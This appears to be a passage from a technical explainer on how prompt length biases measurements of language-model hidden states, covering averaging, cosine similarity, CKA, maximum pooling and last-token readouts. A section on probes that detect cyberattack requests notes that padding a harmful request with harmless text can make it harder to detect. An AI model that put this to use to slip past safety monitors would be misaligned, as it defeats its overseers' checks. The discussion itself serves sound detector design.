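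A word2vec vector is the same wherever the word appears, so position and context can't explain this. Differences in vocabulary between long and short sentences explain little of it, because accuracy fell only slightly when Adi and colleagues replaced every word with a random one. They found that the norm of the average decreased steadily with length, most steeply among short sentences, as the formula predicts. They point out that the coordinates of word vectors are centered roughly around zero, which makes |μ| small and ρ large.

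### The first token and correlated tokens

A language model's hidden states depart from this simple model in at least two ways. One involves the first token, whose vector has a weight of 1/n in the average. In the running example, it contributes a vector of norm 30 to the average of 20 tokens and one of norm 7.5 to the average of 80.

Suppose that the later tokens have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each other and that the first token is orthogonal to them all. The averaged vector then has a norm of 41.7 for 20 tokens and 30.4 for 80, a fall of 27%. Without the first token, the norms are 30.5 and 29.9, a fall of 2%. In a strongly anisotropic model, the first token can therefore cause almost all of the fall in norm.

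The other departure is that the tokens of one prompt aren't independent. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split each hidden state into four parts:

hidden state = global mean + position part + context part + residual

The position part depends only on a token's position, and the context part depends only on which text the token is in. Both were estimated by averaging over thousands of text samples in models including GPT-2, BERT and Llama 2.

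Averaging over the tokens of a prompt shrinks the residual but leaves the context part at full size. In terms of the earlier formula, the noise vectors of two tokens from the same prompt are positively correlated. If their correlation is r, the noise contributes

E × (r + (1 − r)/n)

to the squared norm instead of E/n. With ρ = 41 and r = 0.1, the norm falls from 2.64|μ| at 20 tokens to 2.36|μ| at 80. That is a decline of 11% instead of 30%, so even a weak correlation slows the decline considerably. It also stops the norm from falling all the way to |μ|.

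Song and Zhong found that the context part clusters by topic, so it carries information about content. In GPT-2, on a collection of web texts, the average cosine similarity between context parts was 0.44 within a cluster and 0.10 between clusters. A difference in the norm of the averaged vector can therefore reflect both a difference in content and a difference in how much of the residual has cancelled.

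The position part also makes the average depend on prompt length, because its mean over the first 20 positions generally differs from its mean over the first 80. Song and Zhong measured its size relative to the hidden states, after subtracting the global mean from them, as 0.76 to 0.84 in GPT-2 and 0.07 to 0.21 in Llama 2.

Position probably explains why sentence length is also easy to recover from BERT, an encoder that adds a position vector to each input token. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, averaged BERT's token vectors and trained a regression to estimate the number of words. After rounding, the estimate was right for 91% of sentences using the first layer's vectors and 44% using the last layer's. They attribute the decline to position information fading through the layers.

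In the higher layers, periods and the separator that ends each input contributed most to the estimate. Mohebbi and colleagues found that these tokens keep some position information. A simpler effect may also contribute. A distinctive token that occurs once in an n-token input makes up 1/n of the average, so n can be inferred from the size of the token's trace in the averaged vector.

### Sparsity can rise or fall

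The averaged vector's norm can only fall as independent noise cancels, but its sparsity can rise or fall. Sparsity falls when the tokens are active in different coordinates, as with (3, 4, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 4) earlier.

Averaging raises sparsity when the noise is spread over many coordinates and the shared mean is concentrated in a few. As the noise cancels, the average looks more and more like the mean. The table below uses the dimensions of Mitra and Kumar's simulation, with a mean of norm 10 and Gaussian noise of variance 1 in each of 4,096 coordinates. Only the shape of the mean differs between the two columns:

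| Tokens averaged | Hoyer sparsity, mean in 4 coordinates | Hoyer sparsity, mean spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 80 | 0.52 | 0.15 |

A single token has nearly the same sparsity in both cases, because noise makes up most of its vector. At 80 tokens, the sparsities are very different. The norm of the averaged vector is the same in both columns at every length, so it can't be used to predict whether sparsity will rise or fall.

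Some real models resemble the concentrated case. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) examines BERT and RoBERTa, whose hidden states have a few coordinates with unusually high or low values in every token. The paper's hypothesis is that these coordinates are the main cause of anisotropy in both models. In such a model, a longer prompt should produce a sparser averaged vector.

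Including the first token would have the opposite effect, making shorter prompts look sparser. In the running example, under the same assumptions as before, the first token's few huge coordinates supply 52% of the averaged vector's squared norm at 20 tokens and 6% at 80. Leaving out the first token can therefore reverse the sign of the length artifact in the averaged vector's sparsity.

### Cosine similarity between averaged vectors

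Researchers also use averaged vectors to compare two texts, by taking the cosine similarity between them. Length affects this measure through the norms. If the two texts share the mean μ and their noise is independent, the expected dot product of their averages is |μ|² at any length. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the two norms, and both norms fall with length. For texts of m and n tokens, Mitra and Kumar derive

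expected cosine ≈ 1 / (√(1 + ρ/m) × √(1 + ρ/n))

which rises with both m and n. With ρ = 41, the expected cosine is 0.33 for two unrelated 20-token texts and 0.66 for two unrelated 80-token texts.

Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, measured the effect on real text. They cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words, so the writers and topics were the same at every length. They then computed the average cosine similarity between comments at each length. With averaged vectors from the encoder DeBERTa-v3, it rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150.

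The rise is smaller than it would be if tokens were independent, in which case a cosine of 0.904 at 10 words would imply about 0.993 at 150 words. A likely reason is that tokens within a comment are correlated, so averaging doesn't remove the comment's context part, which keeps the comments apart. However, in an encoder like DeBERTa, every token attends to the whole text, so shortening a comment also changes the hidden states of the remaining words.

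The size and even the sign of this artifact vary, so they have to be measured for the model and texts being studied. In BGE, an encoder trained to judge sentence similarity, the cosine rose from 0.452 to 0.612, a larger rise than in DeBERTa. In mpnet, another encoder trained for the same purpose, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no steady trend. On answers from the Stack Exchange question sites, BGE's cosine was nearly flat and mpnet's fell with length up to about 40 words.

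These changes were large enough to produce a false finding. Liu had earlier reported that conservative Reddit users' comments became more alike after the release of ChatGPT, relative to liberal users' comments. Conservative users' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, from any user and any year. The replacements reproduced 81% of the reported difference between the groups.

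Subtracting the overall mean vector removes the shared direction, but it can't remove a length effect if the typical averaged vector changes with length. When Liu and Shu tried it on the shortened comments, the DeBERTa cosine was 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150. Very short and very long comments each lay in their own region away from the overall mean.

### Length and "Python proximity"

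Mitra and Kumar applied their formula to the claim that code models process other programming languages by way of Python. They question the evidence for this claim, which is that averaged hidden states for other languages have a high cosine similarity with those for Python. They used 164 programming problems, each with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, and averaged the similarities over the middle layers of four models.

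A language's Python proximity is its similarity to Python minus its average similarity to the other languages. Mitra and Kumar tried to predict it from three properties of each problem: the ratio of the shortest to the longest token count, the range of syntax-tree depths, and the share of tokens the solutions have in common.

| Model | Variance explained by length ratio alone | 95% interval | Standardized coefficient of length ratio |
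|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 72% | 62–80% | 0.86 |
| CodeLlama-7B-Python | 75% | 66–81% | 0.88 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 67% | 54–76% | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 52% | 36–67% | 0.74 |

The coefficient comes from a regression with all three predictors. It gives the change in Python proximity, in standard deviations, when the length ratio rises by one standard deviation. Adding the other two predictors to a length-only regression explained at most about one more percentage point of the variance.

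They found weaker relationships in natural language. For Mistral-7B, the length ratio explained 23% of the variance in cosine similarity across 442 English–French sentence pairs and 33% across 428 English–German pairs.

The correlation with length is strong, but Mitra and Kumar's own formula implies that a shorter text has a lower cosine with everything else, because more noise is left in its average. Python solutions usually have the fewest tokens, so their length should lower Python's similarity to the other languages, rather than inflate it as Mitra and Kumar argue. If the Python solution has 100 tokens, the others have 150, and ρ = 41, the expected cosine is 0.75 between Python and another language, and 0.79 between two of the others. Python should then look less central, with a proximity of about −0.04.

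The formula can still account for the positive coefficients, because Python's disadvantage disappears and its proximity rises toward zero as the length ratio approaches 1. So length may explain why Python proximity varies from problem to problem, but it can't explain why Python would be ahead on average. A better test of whether Python is ahead would be to measure its proximity on problems where all four solutions have the same number of tokens.

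Differences in content could also produce part of the correlation. A Python solution may be much shorter than the others because it uses a compact expression where they need a loop. The solutions then differ in structure as well as length, and a model could reasonably represent them differently. Syntax-tree depth is only a rough control for this, so the 52% to 75% is better treated as an upper limit on the length artifact than as an estimate.

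### Which models the formula applies to

Mitra and Kumar attribute the length effect to high anisotropy and say that it grows in proportion to ρ. These statements can't both be right, because ρ is low when anisotropy is high. Their model assumes that the norm of the shared mean is much larger than the typical norm of the noise, so ρ should be far below 1. But in their simulation, the shared mean has norm 10 and the noise has a typical norm of 64.

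That simulation used 200 pairs of averaged random vectors. One vector in each pair averaged 100 tokens, and the other averaged between 100 and 333. The formula gives an expected cosine of 0.71 when both have 100 tokens and 0.79 when the longer one has 333. The simulation confirms the arithmetic without using a language model. But its vectors are barely anisotropic, since two single tokens have a cosine of only 0.02. With ρ = 0.1, which fits the model's assumption, the same change in length would move the cosine by less than 0.001.

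The effect is largest at intermediate values of ρ. When ρ is close to zero, all averages already point in nearly the same direction, and when ρ is very large, they share too little for their cosine to rise much. Between pairs of 20-token texts and pairs of 80-token texts, the gap in cosine is widest at ρ = 40, where the values are 0.33 and 0.67, compared with 0.95 and 0.99 at ρ = 1.

A small effect can explain most of the variance in a regression, because the share explained doesn't depend on the scale of the differences. If every cosine lies between 0.98 and 0.99, prompt length could account for nearly all the variation within that range. Researchers should report the slope in the original units as well as the explained variance.

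The same confusion appears in Mitra and Kumar's explanation of their results for CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in a common space. They paired 400 synthetic captions of different lengths with one fixed image of random noise. Caption length explained 21% of the variance in text–image cosine when they used the end-of-sequence token, and less than 1% when they averaged the caption's tokens. They argue that averaging has little effect because CLIP's training lowers anisotropy and so makes ρ small, but lower anisotropy means a larger ρ.

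The formula may not apply to this experiment. It assumes that both averages come from the same distribution with the same mean, but here one side was always the vector of a single image. Averaging removed most of a length effect that was present in the last token, which is a useful observation but doesn't support the proposed mechanism.

Mitra and Kumar extend their criticism to earlier work on natural language, including *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), which they describe as relying on the cosine similarity of averaged vectors. However, that paper's first evidence comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to intermediate hidden states to see which next token each one predicts. The logit lens gives a separate prediction at each position, without averaging over the prompt, so an artifact in the cosine similarity of averaged vectors wouldn't undermine that evidence.

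### Centered kernel alignment as an alternative

As a replacement for the cosine between averages, Mitra and Kumar recommend centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two sets of vectors without averaging them. Put one set in the rows of a matrix X and the other in the rows of Y, so that each row of X is paired with a row of Y. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

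where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high when pairs of tokens that are similar in X are also similar in Y.

When Mitra and Kumar replaced cosine with CKA, the variance in Python proximity explained by all three predictors in CodeLlama-7B fell from 72% to 13%, and the coefficient of the length ratio changed from +0.86 to −0.37. For the sentence pairs in Mistral-7B, the length ratio explained less than 1% of the variance in CKA. They conclude that Python's apparent special role came from the metric.

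This conclusion warrants caution because the CKA score covers only tokens that appear in both texts, such as names, numbers and punctuation. These may be the tokens that a model represents most similarly in any two languages. CKA needs paired rows, and two texts of different lengths have no natural pairing, so Mitra and Kumar paired the shared tokens. For natural language, they required at least three shared tokens per sentence pair.

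They also say, incorrectly, that CKA is unaffected by any invertible linear transformation and that shifting all the vectors along μ is such a transformation. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), who introduced CKA for comparing neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, show that it is unaffected by rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, but not by invertible linear transformations in general. Adding a constant vector isn't a linear transformation, and CKA ignores μ only because centering the columns removes it.

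Mitra and Kumar's results raise doubts about whether they applied centering consistently. They report the RV coefficient as a separate metric from CKA, with a length coefficient of +0.51 against −0.37 for CKA. According to Kornblith and colleagues, linear CKA and the RV coefficient are equivalent, so the two should have agreed. Centering one and not the other could cause such a disagreement. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012) gives an example in which uncentered alignment correlated negatively with a classifier's accuracy while centered alignment correlated positively.

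CKA can also depend on length. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, show that the standard estimate approaches 1 even for unrelated random data when there are few samples and many dimensions. For two sets of N random vectors with d coordinates each, the approximation they use reduces to d / (d + N + 1). With 4,096 coordinates it gives

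| Paired tokens | Expected CKA for unrelated random vectors |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.999 |
| 20 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.976 |
| 1,000 | 0.804 |

Mitra and Kumar report an average CKA of 0.9997 for Mistral-7B on both language pairs and describe the convergence between languages as nearly saturated. That score doesn't establish convergence, because random vectors would score 0.999 on three tokens. The random-vector approximation isn't a reliable baseline for real hidden states, though, because their energy is often concentrated in far fewer than 4,096 coordinates. CodeLlama-7B, for example, had an average CKA of only 0.65.

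Murphy and colleagues recommend using debiased CKA with a shuffled control, which means recomputing the score after breaking the pairing between rows. When they compared brain recordings with image models, standard CKA gave shuffled data almost the same scores as correctly paired data. Debiased CKA was close to zero for the shuffled data.

The usual correction, described in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), divides by N(N − 3), so it is undefined for exactly three tokens. It doesn't remove all the bias, and *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) proves that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. The shuffled control is therefore the more practical check for prompts with few shared tokens.

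## Taking the maximum over tokens, and how it depends on length

In an average over 80 tokens, one unusual token has a weight of 1/80 and hardly changes the result. Researchers looking for such tokens often take the maximum instead, which keeps the token's full value. But a longer prompt has more tokens that could be unusual, so its maximum tends to be higher.

"Taking the maximum" can mean several calculations. For a prompt with the hidden states (3, 4, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 4), they give:

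- The largest norm of any token, which is 5.
- The coordinate-wise maximum, a vector made of the largest value in each coordinate. Here it is (3, 4, 3, 4), which has norm 7.07 and Hoyer sparsity 0.02.
- The set of units that are active at any token. Here it contains all four units, although each token has only two active ones.

### The largest norm and the first token

In the running example, the largest norm is 600 in both groups because it always comes from the first token, so taking the maximum removes the 30% gap seen in the average norm. However, the maximum also barely depends on the prompt's content. When every prompt starts with the same BOS token, the first token's norm doesn't vary, and a later token would need about 14 times its usual norm to affect the maximum.

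The highest token-level Hoyer sparsity has the same problem wherever massive activations push the first token's score close to 1. The problem is smaller in models with gated attention, where later tokens can determine the maximum.

Without the first token, the largest norm in the running example is 42 in both groups, but only because every later token has the same norm. When those norms vary, the maximum depends on length.

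### How the maximum grows with the number of tokens

Suppose the values of n tokens are independent draws from one distribution, and F(x) is the probability that a single value is at most x. The maximum is at most x only if all n values are, so

probability that the maximum is at most x = F(x)ⁿ

For any x that a token can exceed, this probability falls as n grows. For draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected maximum is

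| Tokens | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.16 | 2.43 | 2.67 |

Each doubling adds a little less than the one before, but the growth never stops.

If the later tokens' norms have a mean of 42 and a standard deviation of 5, as in the earlier calculation for averages, the expected largest norm is 51.2 for a group A prompt, which has 19 later tokens, and 54.1 for a group B prompt, which has 79. The gap of 2.9 is larger than the standard deviation of the maximum within either group, which is about 2.6 in group A and 2.2 in group B.

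The longer prompt tends to have the higher maximum even if the values aren't normally distributed. If the 19 token values from a short prompt and the 79 from a long one are all independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each of the 98 is equally likely to be the largest. The long prompt therefore has the higher maximum with probability 79/98, or about 81%. A classifier that used only the maximum could separate the two groups quite well, even though their token values come from the same distribution.

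### Correlated tokens and heavy tails

Real token values are correlated and often have heavier tails than a normal distribution. The table shows how much this matters, with each expected maximum given in standard deviations above the mean:

| Token values | 20 tokens | 80 tokens | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, independent | 1.87 | 2.43 | 0.56 |
| Normal, correlation 0.5 between all tokens of a prompt | 1.32 | 1.72 | 0.40 |
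| Normal, in blocks of four equal values | 1.16 | 1.87 | 0.70 |
| Exponential, independent | 2.60 | 3.97 | 1.37 |
| Uniform, independent | 1.57 | 1.69 | 0.12 |

When activations at every pair of tokens in a prompt have correlation r, part of their variation is common to all the tokens, and taking the maximum can't increase that part. The expected maximum is therefore √(1 − r) times what it would be for independent tokens, and the difference in expected maximum between long and short prompts is reduced by the same factor.

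Correlation between neighboring tokens lowers the number of independent values. With blocks of four equal values, 20 tokens give 5 independent draws and 80 tokens give 20. Both maxima are lower than for independent tokens, but the gap between them is wider because the maximum grows fastest when there are few draws.

The tail of the distribution has the largest effect on how the maximum grows with prompt length. An exponential distribution has a heavier tail than a normal one, and its expected maximum rises by about 0.7 standard deviations each time the number of tokens doubles. A uniform distribution has an upper limit, so its maximum soon levels off. Hoyer sparsity can't exceed 1, so its maximum must eventually level off too.

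Massive activations at punctuation or common words create an extremely heavy tail. Suppose 1% of later tokens have norm 600. The probability that a prompt contains at least one of them is then 17% in group A, with 19 later tokens, and 55% in group B, with 79. The expected largest norm is about 147 in group A and 353 in group B. In a model with such outliers, the researcher has to exclude them along with the first token.

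### The coordinate-wise maximum

For a whole vector, the growth happens in every coordinate at once. If each token has 4,096 independent standard normal coordinates, the coordinate-wise maximum has these properties:

| Tokens | Norm, relative to a single token | Hoyer sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 1.94 | 0.04 |
| 80 | 2.47 | 0.02 |

The norm of the vector of maximums over tokens rises by 27% between 20 and 80 tokens, whereas the norm of an averaged vector falls with length. Its sparsity drops toward zero because all the coordinates end up at similar positive values.

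The first token can hide this growth. If its norm of 600 comes from a few large positive coordinates, and the later tokens have norm 42 spread evenly over the other coordinates, the norm of the maximum vector is about 605 for 20 tokens and 609 for 80. The other coordinates still grow by 27%, but they contribute little to the norm. If the first token's massive activations are negative instead, the ordinary maximum drops them, but a maximum of absolute values keeps them.

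### Units that are active at any token

If a unit is active at each token with probability p, independently of the other tokens, it stays inactive over the whole prompt with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The expected share of units active at least once is therefore

expected share = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each unit is active on any given token with probability p = 0.05, independently across tokens, the expected share of units active on at least one token is 64% for a 20-token prompt and 98% for an 80-token prompt. A researcher who counts the units active anywhere in each prompt would find many more in the longer prompts, although the average number active per token is the same.

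The share of units active at every token instead shrinks as the prompt gets longer, because its expected value is pⁿ. If 90% of the units were active at each token, only 12% would be active at all of 20 tokens and 0.02% at all of 80. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025) describes this rapid shrinkage and notes that it makes permanently active neurons hard to find.

In practice, a prompt uses fewer units than it would if each unit's activations were independent across tokens. *ReLU Strikes Back* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2023) measured this in OPT-6.7B, an older model whose ReLU neurons output exactly zero for any negative input. The paper defines aggregated sparsity as the share of neurons still unused after the first t tokens. About 3% of the neurons are active at each token, so with independent activations only about 1% would be unused after 150 tokens. On prompts from WikiText,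 a collection of Wikipedia articles, about 50% were.

Most newer models use smoother functions that rarely give an exact zero. In the original Llama 7B, Mirzadeh and colleagues found a sparsity of 0% for the same activations. In these models, the growth with length depends on the threshold the researcher sets for "active".

### Why prompts reuse the same units

In *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, Wild and Anderson (2024) trained a six-layer ReLU model with 32,768 neurons per layer and counted the active neurons at different scales. The last column gives the median share of tokens at which a neuron is active, among neurons active at least once in the text.

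| Layer | Active per token | Active anywhere in 512 tokens | Median neuron's share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1% | 12.2% | 13.5% |
| 1 | 6.8% | 71.7% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 58.8% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 50.7% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 58.0% | 0.6% |

If activations were independent across tokens, the middle column would be almost 100% for every layer. Layer 0 is furthest below that because most of its neurons are practically dead, with only 13.3% active anywhere in a batch of 8,192 tokens. Layer 4 has fewer active neurons per token than layer 0 but about four times as many over a whole text. The number of neurons active at one token therefore poorly predicts how strongly a prompt's count will depend on its length.

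*Polar Sparsity* (Shrestha, Settlemyer and colleagues, 2025) also found large differences between layers in the much larger OPT-66B, when combining the active neurons across the texts in each batch. Early layers, with under 1% of neurons active per token, stayed sparse even for large batches, while deeper layers had many more active neurons.

The reuse may occur because some units are used often in all texts, or because nearby tokens from the same passage need the same units. Newer measurements on mixture-of-experts models help separate these explanations. Such a model divides its feed-forward blocks into many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them.

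Ranjan, Teru and colleagues (2026), in *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models*, counted the distinct experts that four consecutive tokens used in each layer. They compared the count with two predictions for independent tokens, one with all experts equally popular and one with their actual popularity:

| Model | Experts per token | Equal popularity | Actual popularity | Measured |
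|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2-57B | 8 of 64 | 26.5 | 26.0 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8 of 128 | 29.1 | 26.9 | 19.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 8 of 384 | 31.0 | 30.2 | 23.3 |

In Qwen3-30B, popularity accounts for 2.2 of the 9.6 missing experts, and reuse between nearby tokens accounts for the other 7.4. This reuse weakens with distance. On average over eight models, adjacent tokens shared 35.1% of their experts, and tokens three positions apart shared 26.4%. These results cover only four tokens, far fewer than a typical prompt contains, so they explain the reuse better than they predict how much of it occurs in a long prompt.

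Training can also change how much neighboring tokens reuse the same experts. In *BlockFFN*, Song, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that in a small model with standard routing, one token left 79% of the experts unused and eight consecutive tokens left 49%. If tokens used experts independently, eight would leave about 15% unused. They also trained a model of similar size to use the same experts for neighboring tokens. In that model, one token left 81% unused and eight consecutive tokens left 71%.

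The number of active units also varies from token to token. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports especially few active neurons on predictable tokens, such as parts of web links, and more on tokens with little earlier context. Two prompts of equal length can therefore have different numbers of active units because their content differs.

### Sparse autoencoder features

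In sparse autoencoders, p is much smaller, so the formula gives a count of active features that is almost proportional to prompt length. If 0.3% of the features are active at each token, then assuming independence, 5.8% will be active somewhere in a 20-token prompt and 21% in an 80-token prompt. With p = 0.05, the count rises by only about half over the same range, because most units are already active within the first 20 tokens.

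Pooling the features into one vector doesn't remove the dependence on length. *Latent Terms* (2026) represents each document by the sum of its tokens' feature values, which worked slightly better for search than the maximum. Feature values are never negative, so both the sum and the maximum are nonzero for every feature that was active anywhere in the document.

A stricter definition of "active" doesn't remove the length effect either. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) counts a feature only when it exceeds the 80th percentile of its own nonzero values, which avoids false positives from weak activations. If this lowers p from 0.3% to 0.06%, the predicted shares become 1.2% and 4.7%, so the longer prompt still has nearly four times as many active features.

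These predictions are probably too high for real text, because the same features tend to recur within a passage. Measurements on neurons and experts don't show how much lower the true figures are, so the researcher should measure the growth on ordinary texts.

### False positives in longer prompts

A detector that flags a prompt when any token scores above a cut-off applies a threshold to the maximum token score. Its false-positive rate follows the same formula as for active units. If 0.1% of the tokens in harmless prompts exceed the cut-off and tokens are independent, the detector wrongly flags 2.0% of 20-token prompts, 7.7% of 80-token prompts and 63% of 1,000-token prompts.

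In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They set each probe's threshold on short prompts and tested it on harmless prompts, both short and very long. The long ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Their main type of maximum probe scores every token with several learned rules and adds up each rule's highest score.

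| Probe | False positives, short prompts | False positives, long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| Maximum, 20 scoring rules | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Maximum in testing but not in training | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| Maximum of an exponential moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Maximum of weighted averages over 10 tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% |

The two sets also differ in content, because Kramár and colleagues made the long prompts by adding whole code repositories to coding questions, and some of the added code may resemble an attack. But the increase for the first probe is smaller than independence would predict. If its short prompts had averaged 1,000 tokens, a rate of 0.3% would have become 93% at 900,000 tokens.

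### Ways to correct for length

One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each prompt length. If harmless tokens have independent standard normal scores, a 1% false-positive rate requires a threshold of 3.29 for 20 tokens and 3.66 for 80. The higher threshold makes detection less sensitive in long prompts. A harmful token whose score averages 4 with a standard deviation of 1 exceeds the threshold 76% of the time in the 20-token prompt and 63% in the 80-token prompt. A user could therefore make a harmful request harder to detect by padding it with harmless text.

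Because real tokens are correlated, the thresholds should come from harmless prompts of each length instead of this formula. That takes a lot of data, since at a false positive rate of 1%, 100 harmless prompts of a given length would produce only one false positive on average.

Another option is to take the maximum over the same number of tokens in every prompt. Using positions 2 to 20 makes the two groups in the running example comparable, but it ignores 60 of the 79 tokens after the first in group B, including anything unusual near the end of those prompts.

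Drawing 19 later tokens at random, and averaging the maximum over many draws, uses the whole prompt. But a single unusual token appears in only 24% of the draws, and the later positions may have a different typical value. When counting active units, tokens drawn at random from a long prompt are also further apart than those from a short one, so they share fewer units and the long prompt still appears to use more. Using a block of consecutive tokens avoids this problem.

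A high quantile depends less on length than the maximum does. For example, the second-highest of 20 values and the fifth-highest of 80 each have 5% of the values above them. If the values are independent and normal, these two are expected to lie 1.41 and 1.58 standard deviations above the mean, a gap of 0.17, compared with 0.56 for the maximum. But a high quantile can miss a short harmful passage. In a 10,000-token prompt, 500 tokens can lie above this quantile, so the passage's scores could be arbitrarily high without triggering the detector.

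Averaging over short windows before taking the maximum reduces the influence of isolated high scores while still responding to a harmful passage several tokens long. But a single high-scoring token counts for only a tenth of the average in an unweighted 10-token window, and longer prompts still have more windows. Kramár and colleagues also trained a probe directly on long prompts. This kept its false-positive rate on them to 1.2% but made training 22 times as expensive.

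## Reading only the last token, and what length still changes there

A statistic computed only on the last token needs no rule for combining tokens. The first token's large norm doesn't enter it, values from different tokens can't cancel, and a longer prompt doesn't give more chances for an unusually high value. The last token is also a natural choice in a decoder-only model because only that token can attend to the whole prompt. The model also predicts the first token of its answer from the last token's hidden state in the last layer.

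In the running example, the last token has norm 42 in both groups, so the 30% gap in the average norm disappears. This happens only because the example's position profile is flat after the first token. The last token of an n-token prompt is at position n, so the statistic's expected value is s(n), the profile's value at that position.

If the later norms instead rise by 0.05 per position, the norms of the last tokens in the 20-token and 80-token prompts differ by 3.0. This is twice the 1.5 gap between the averages without the first token, because those averages also include the early positions that both groups share.

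A single token is noisier than an average. If token norms have a standard deviation of 5, so does the last-token statistic, while averaging over each prompt's tokens reduces it to about 1.1 in one group and 0.6 in the other. But a length artifact would still show up in a study of ordinary size, because with 100 prompts in each group, a gap of 3.0 is more than four standard errors. The last token can even be the worse choice, as in Mitra and Kumar's CLIP experiment, where caption length affected the end token much more than the average.

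### How more context changes the last token

Attention averages over tokens even when the researcher reads only the last one. The last token combines information from 80 tokens in an 80-token prompt and from 20 in a 20-token prompt. In Peng and colleagues' model of attention, with equal weights and a similarity of 0.5 to the common direction, the norm of the attention output is about 5% smaller for the 80-token prompt.

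Extra context also weakens the influence of a fixed piece of text. If all attention weights are equal, a 10-token instruction receives half of the last token's attention when 10 more tokens follow it, and one-eighth when 70 follow.

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) measured how quickly such an influence fades. The experiment put the same continuation after two different prompts and subtracted the hidden states at the same token of the continuation. Any difference had to come from the prompts, because the continuation was identical. The prompt pairs ranged from sentences that differed in one word to unrelated sentences, and the continuations were Wikipedia passages.

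The difference shrank roughly as a power of the distance t from the end of the prompt:

difference ∝ t^(−α)

Beyond the first layers, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained ones with the same architecture. At the trained rates, an instruction 70 tokens back leaves a trace 26% to 34% as large as one 10 tokens back. The variation caused by the continuations stayed nearly constant in the trained models while the trace shrank, so the earlier prompt became harder to detect.

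If the last token could learn about the prompt only by attending to it directly, the influence would fall in proportion to the prompt's share of attention. But later tokens also pick up information from the prompt, and the last token attends to them. Xiang calls this relay. In a simplified version with equal attention weights, the difference at distance i after layer l is

δ_l(i) = δ_(l−1)(i) + g / (P + i) × (P + δ_(l−1)(1) + … + δ_(l−1)(i))

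Here P is the prompt's length, g is the strength of each layer's attention output, and the difference is zero before the first layer. The first P in the bracket is the direct contribution, and the terms after it are the relay. With P = 10 and g = 1, the difference at distance 70 is 25% of the difference at distance 10 after one layer. After two layers it is 38%, because relay begins in the second layer.

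Xiang found that training suppresses relay, which fits the faster fading in trained models. Early in training, adding a bias toward the prompt that cancelled the loss of attention stopped the decay, which is causal evidence that the growing context is responsible.

These models had at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and the measured quantity was a difference between whole vectors, which doesn't show whether norm or sparsity rises or falls with length. The result still matters for studies that add an instruction to the start of a question and measure its effect at the last token. The same instruction will tend to have a smaller effect before a long question than before a short one, so a weaker effect on a dataset of long questions doesn't show that the model treats the instruction differently there.

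### Token identity and chat formats

The last token's identity also affects its hidden state. One prompt may end in a question mark, another in a period and a third in a word, and the hidden states of these tokens have different typical values even at the same position.

In models like LLaMA2-7B, the first period also has massive activations, so length can interact with token identity. The last token of a one-sentence prompt ending in a period is an outlier, but in a three-sentence prompt the outlier is at the end of the first sentence and the last token has an ordinary norm. A group of one-sentence prompts could therefore have a far higher last-token norm than a group of longer prompts.

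A chat format usually removes this problem by ending every prompt with the same few tokens, which open the assistant's turn. The last token's position still varies, as does the number of tokens it attends to. With a five-token ending, both numbers are 25 for the 20-token prompt and 85 for the 80-token prompt.

A fixed ending also separates the last token from the text that distinguishes the prompts. A few template tokens make little difference, but a long closing instruction could noticeably weaken the effect the researcher is looking for, as in Xiang's experiment. It therefore helps to keep the ending short. The researcher should also check the tokenized prompts directly, because a script that omits the assistant marker leaves the user's final token at the end.

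### Planned response length

Two groups of prompts can differ at the last token even when they have the same length and ending, because the hidden state there also contains information about the upcoming response. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict how many tokens the model's full response would contain, using only the hidden states that produce the first response token.

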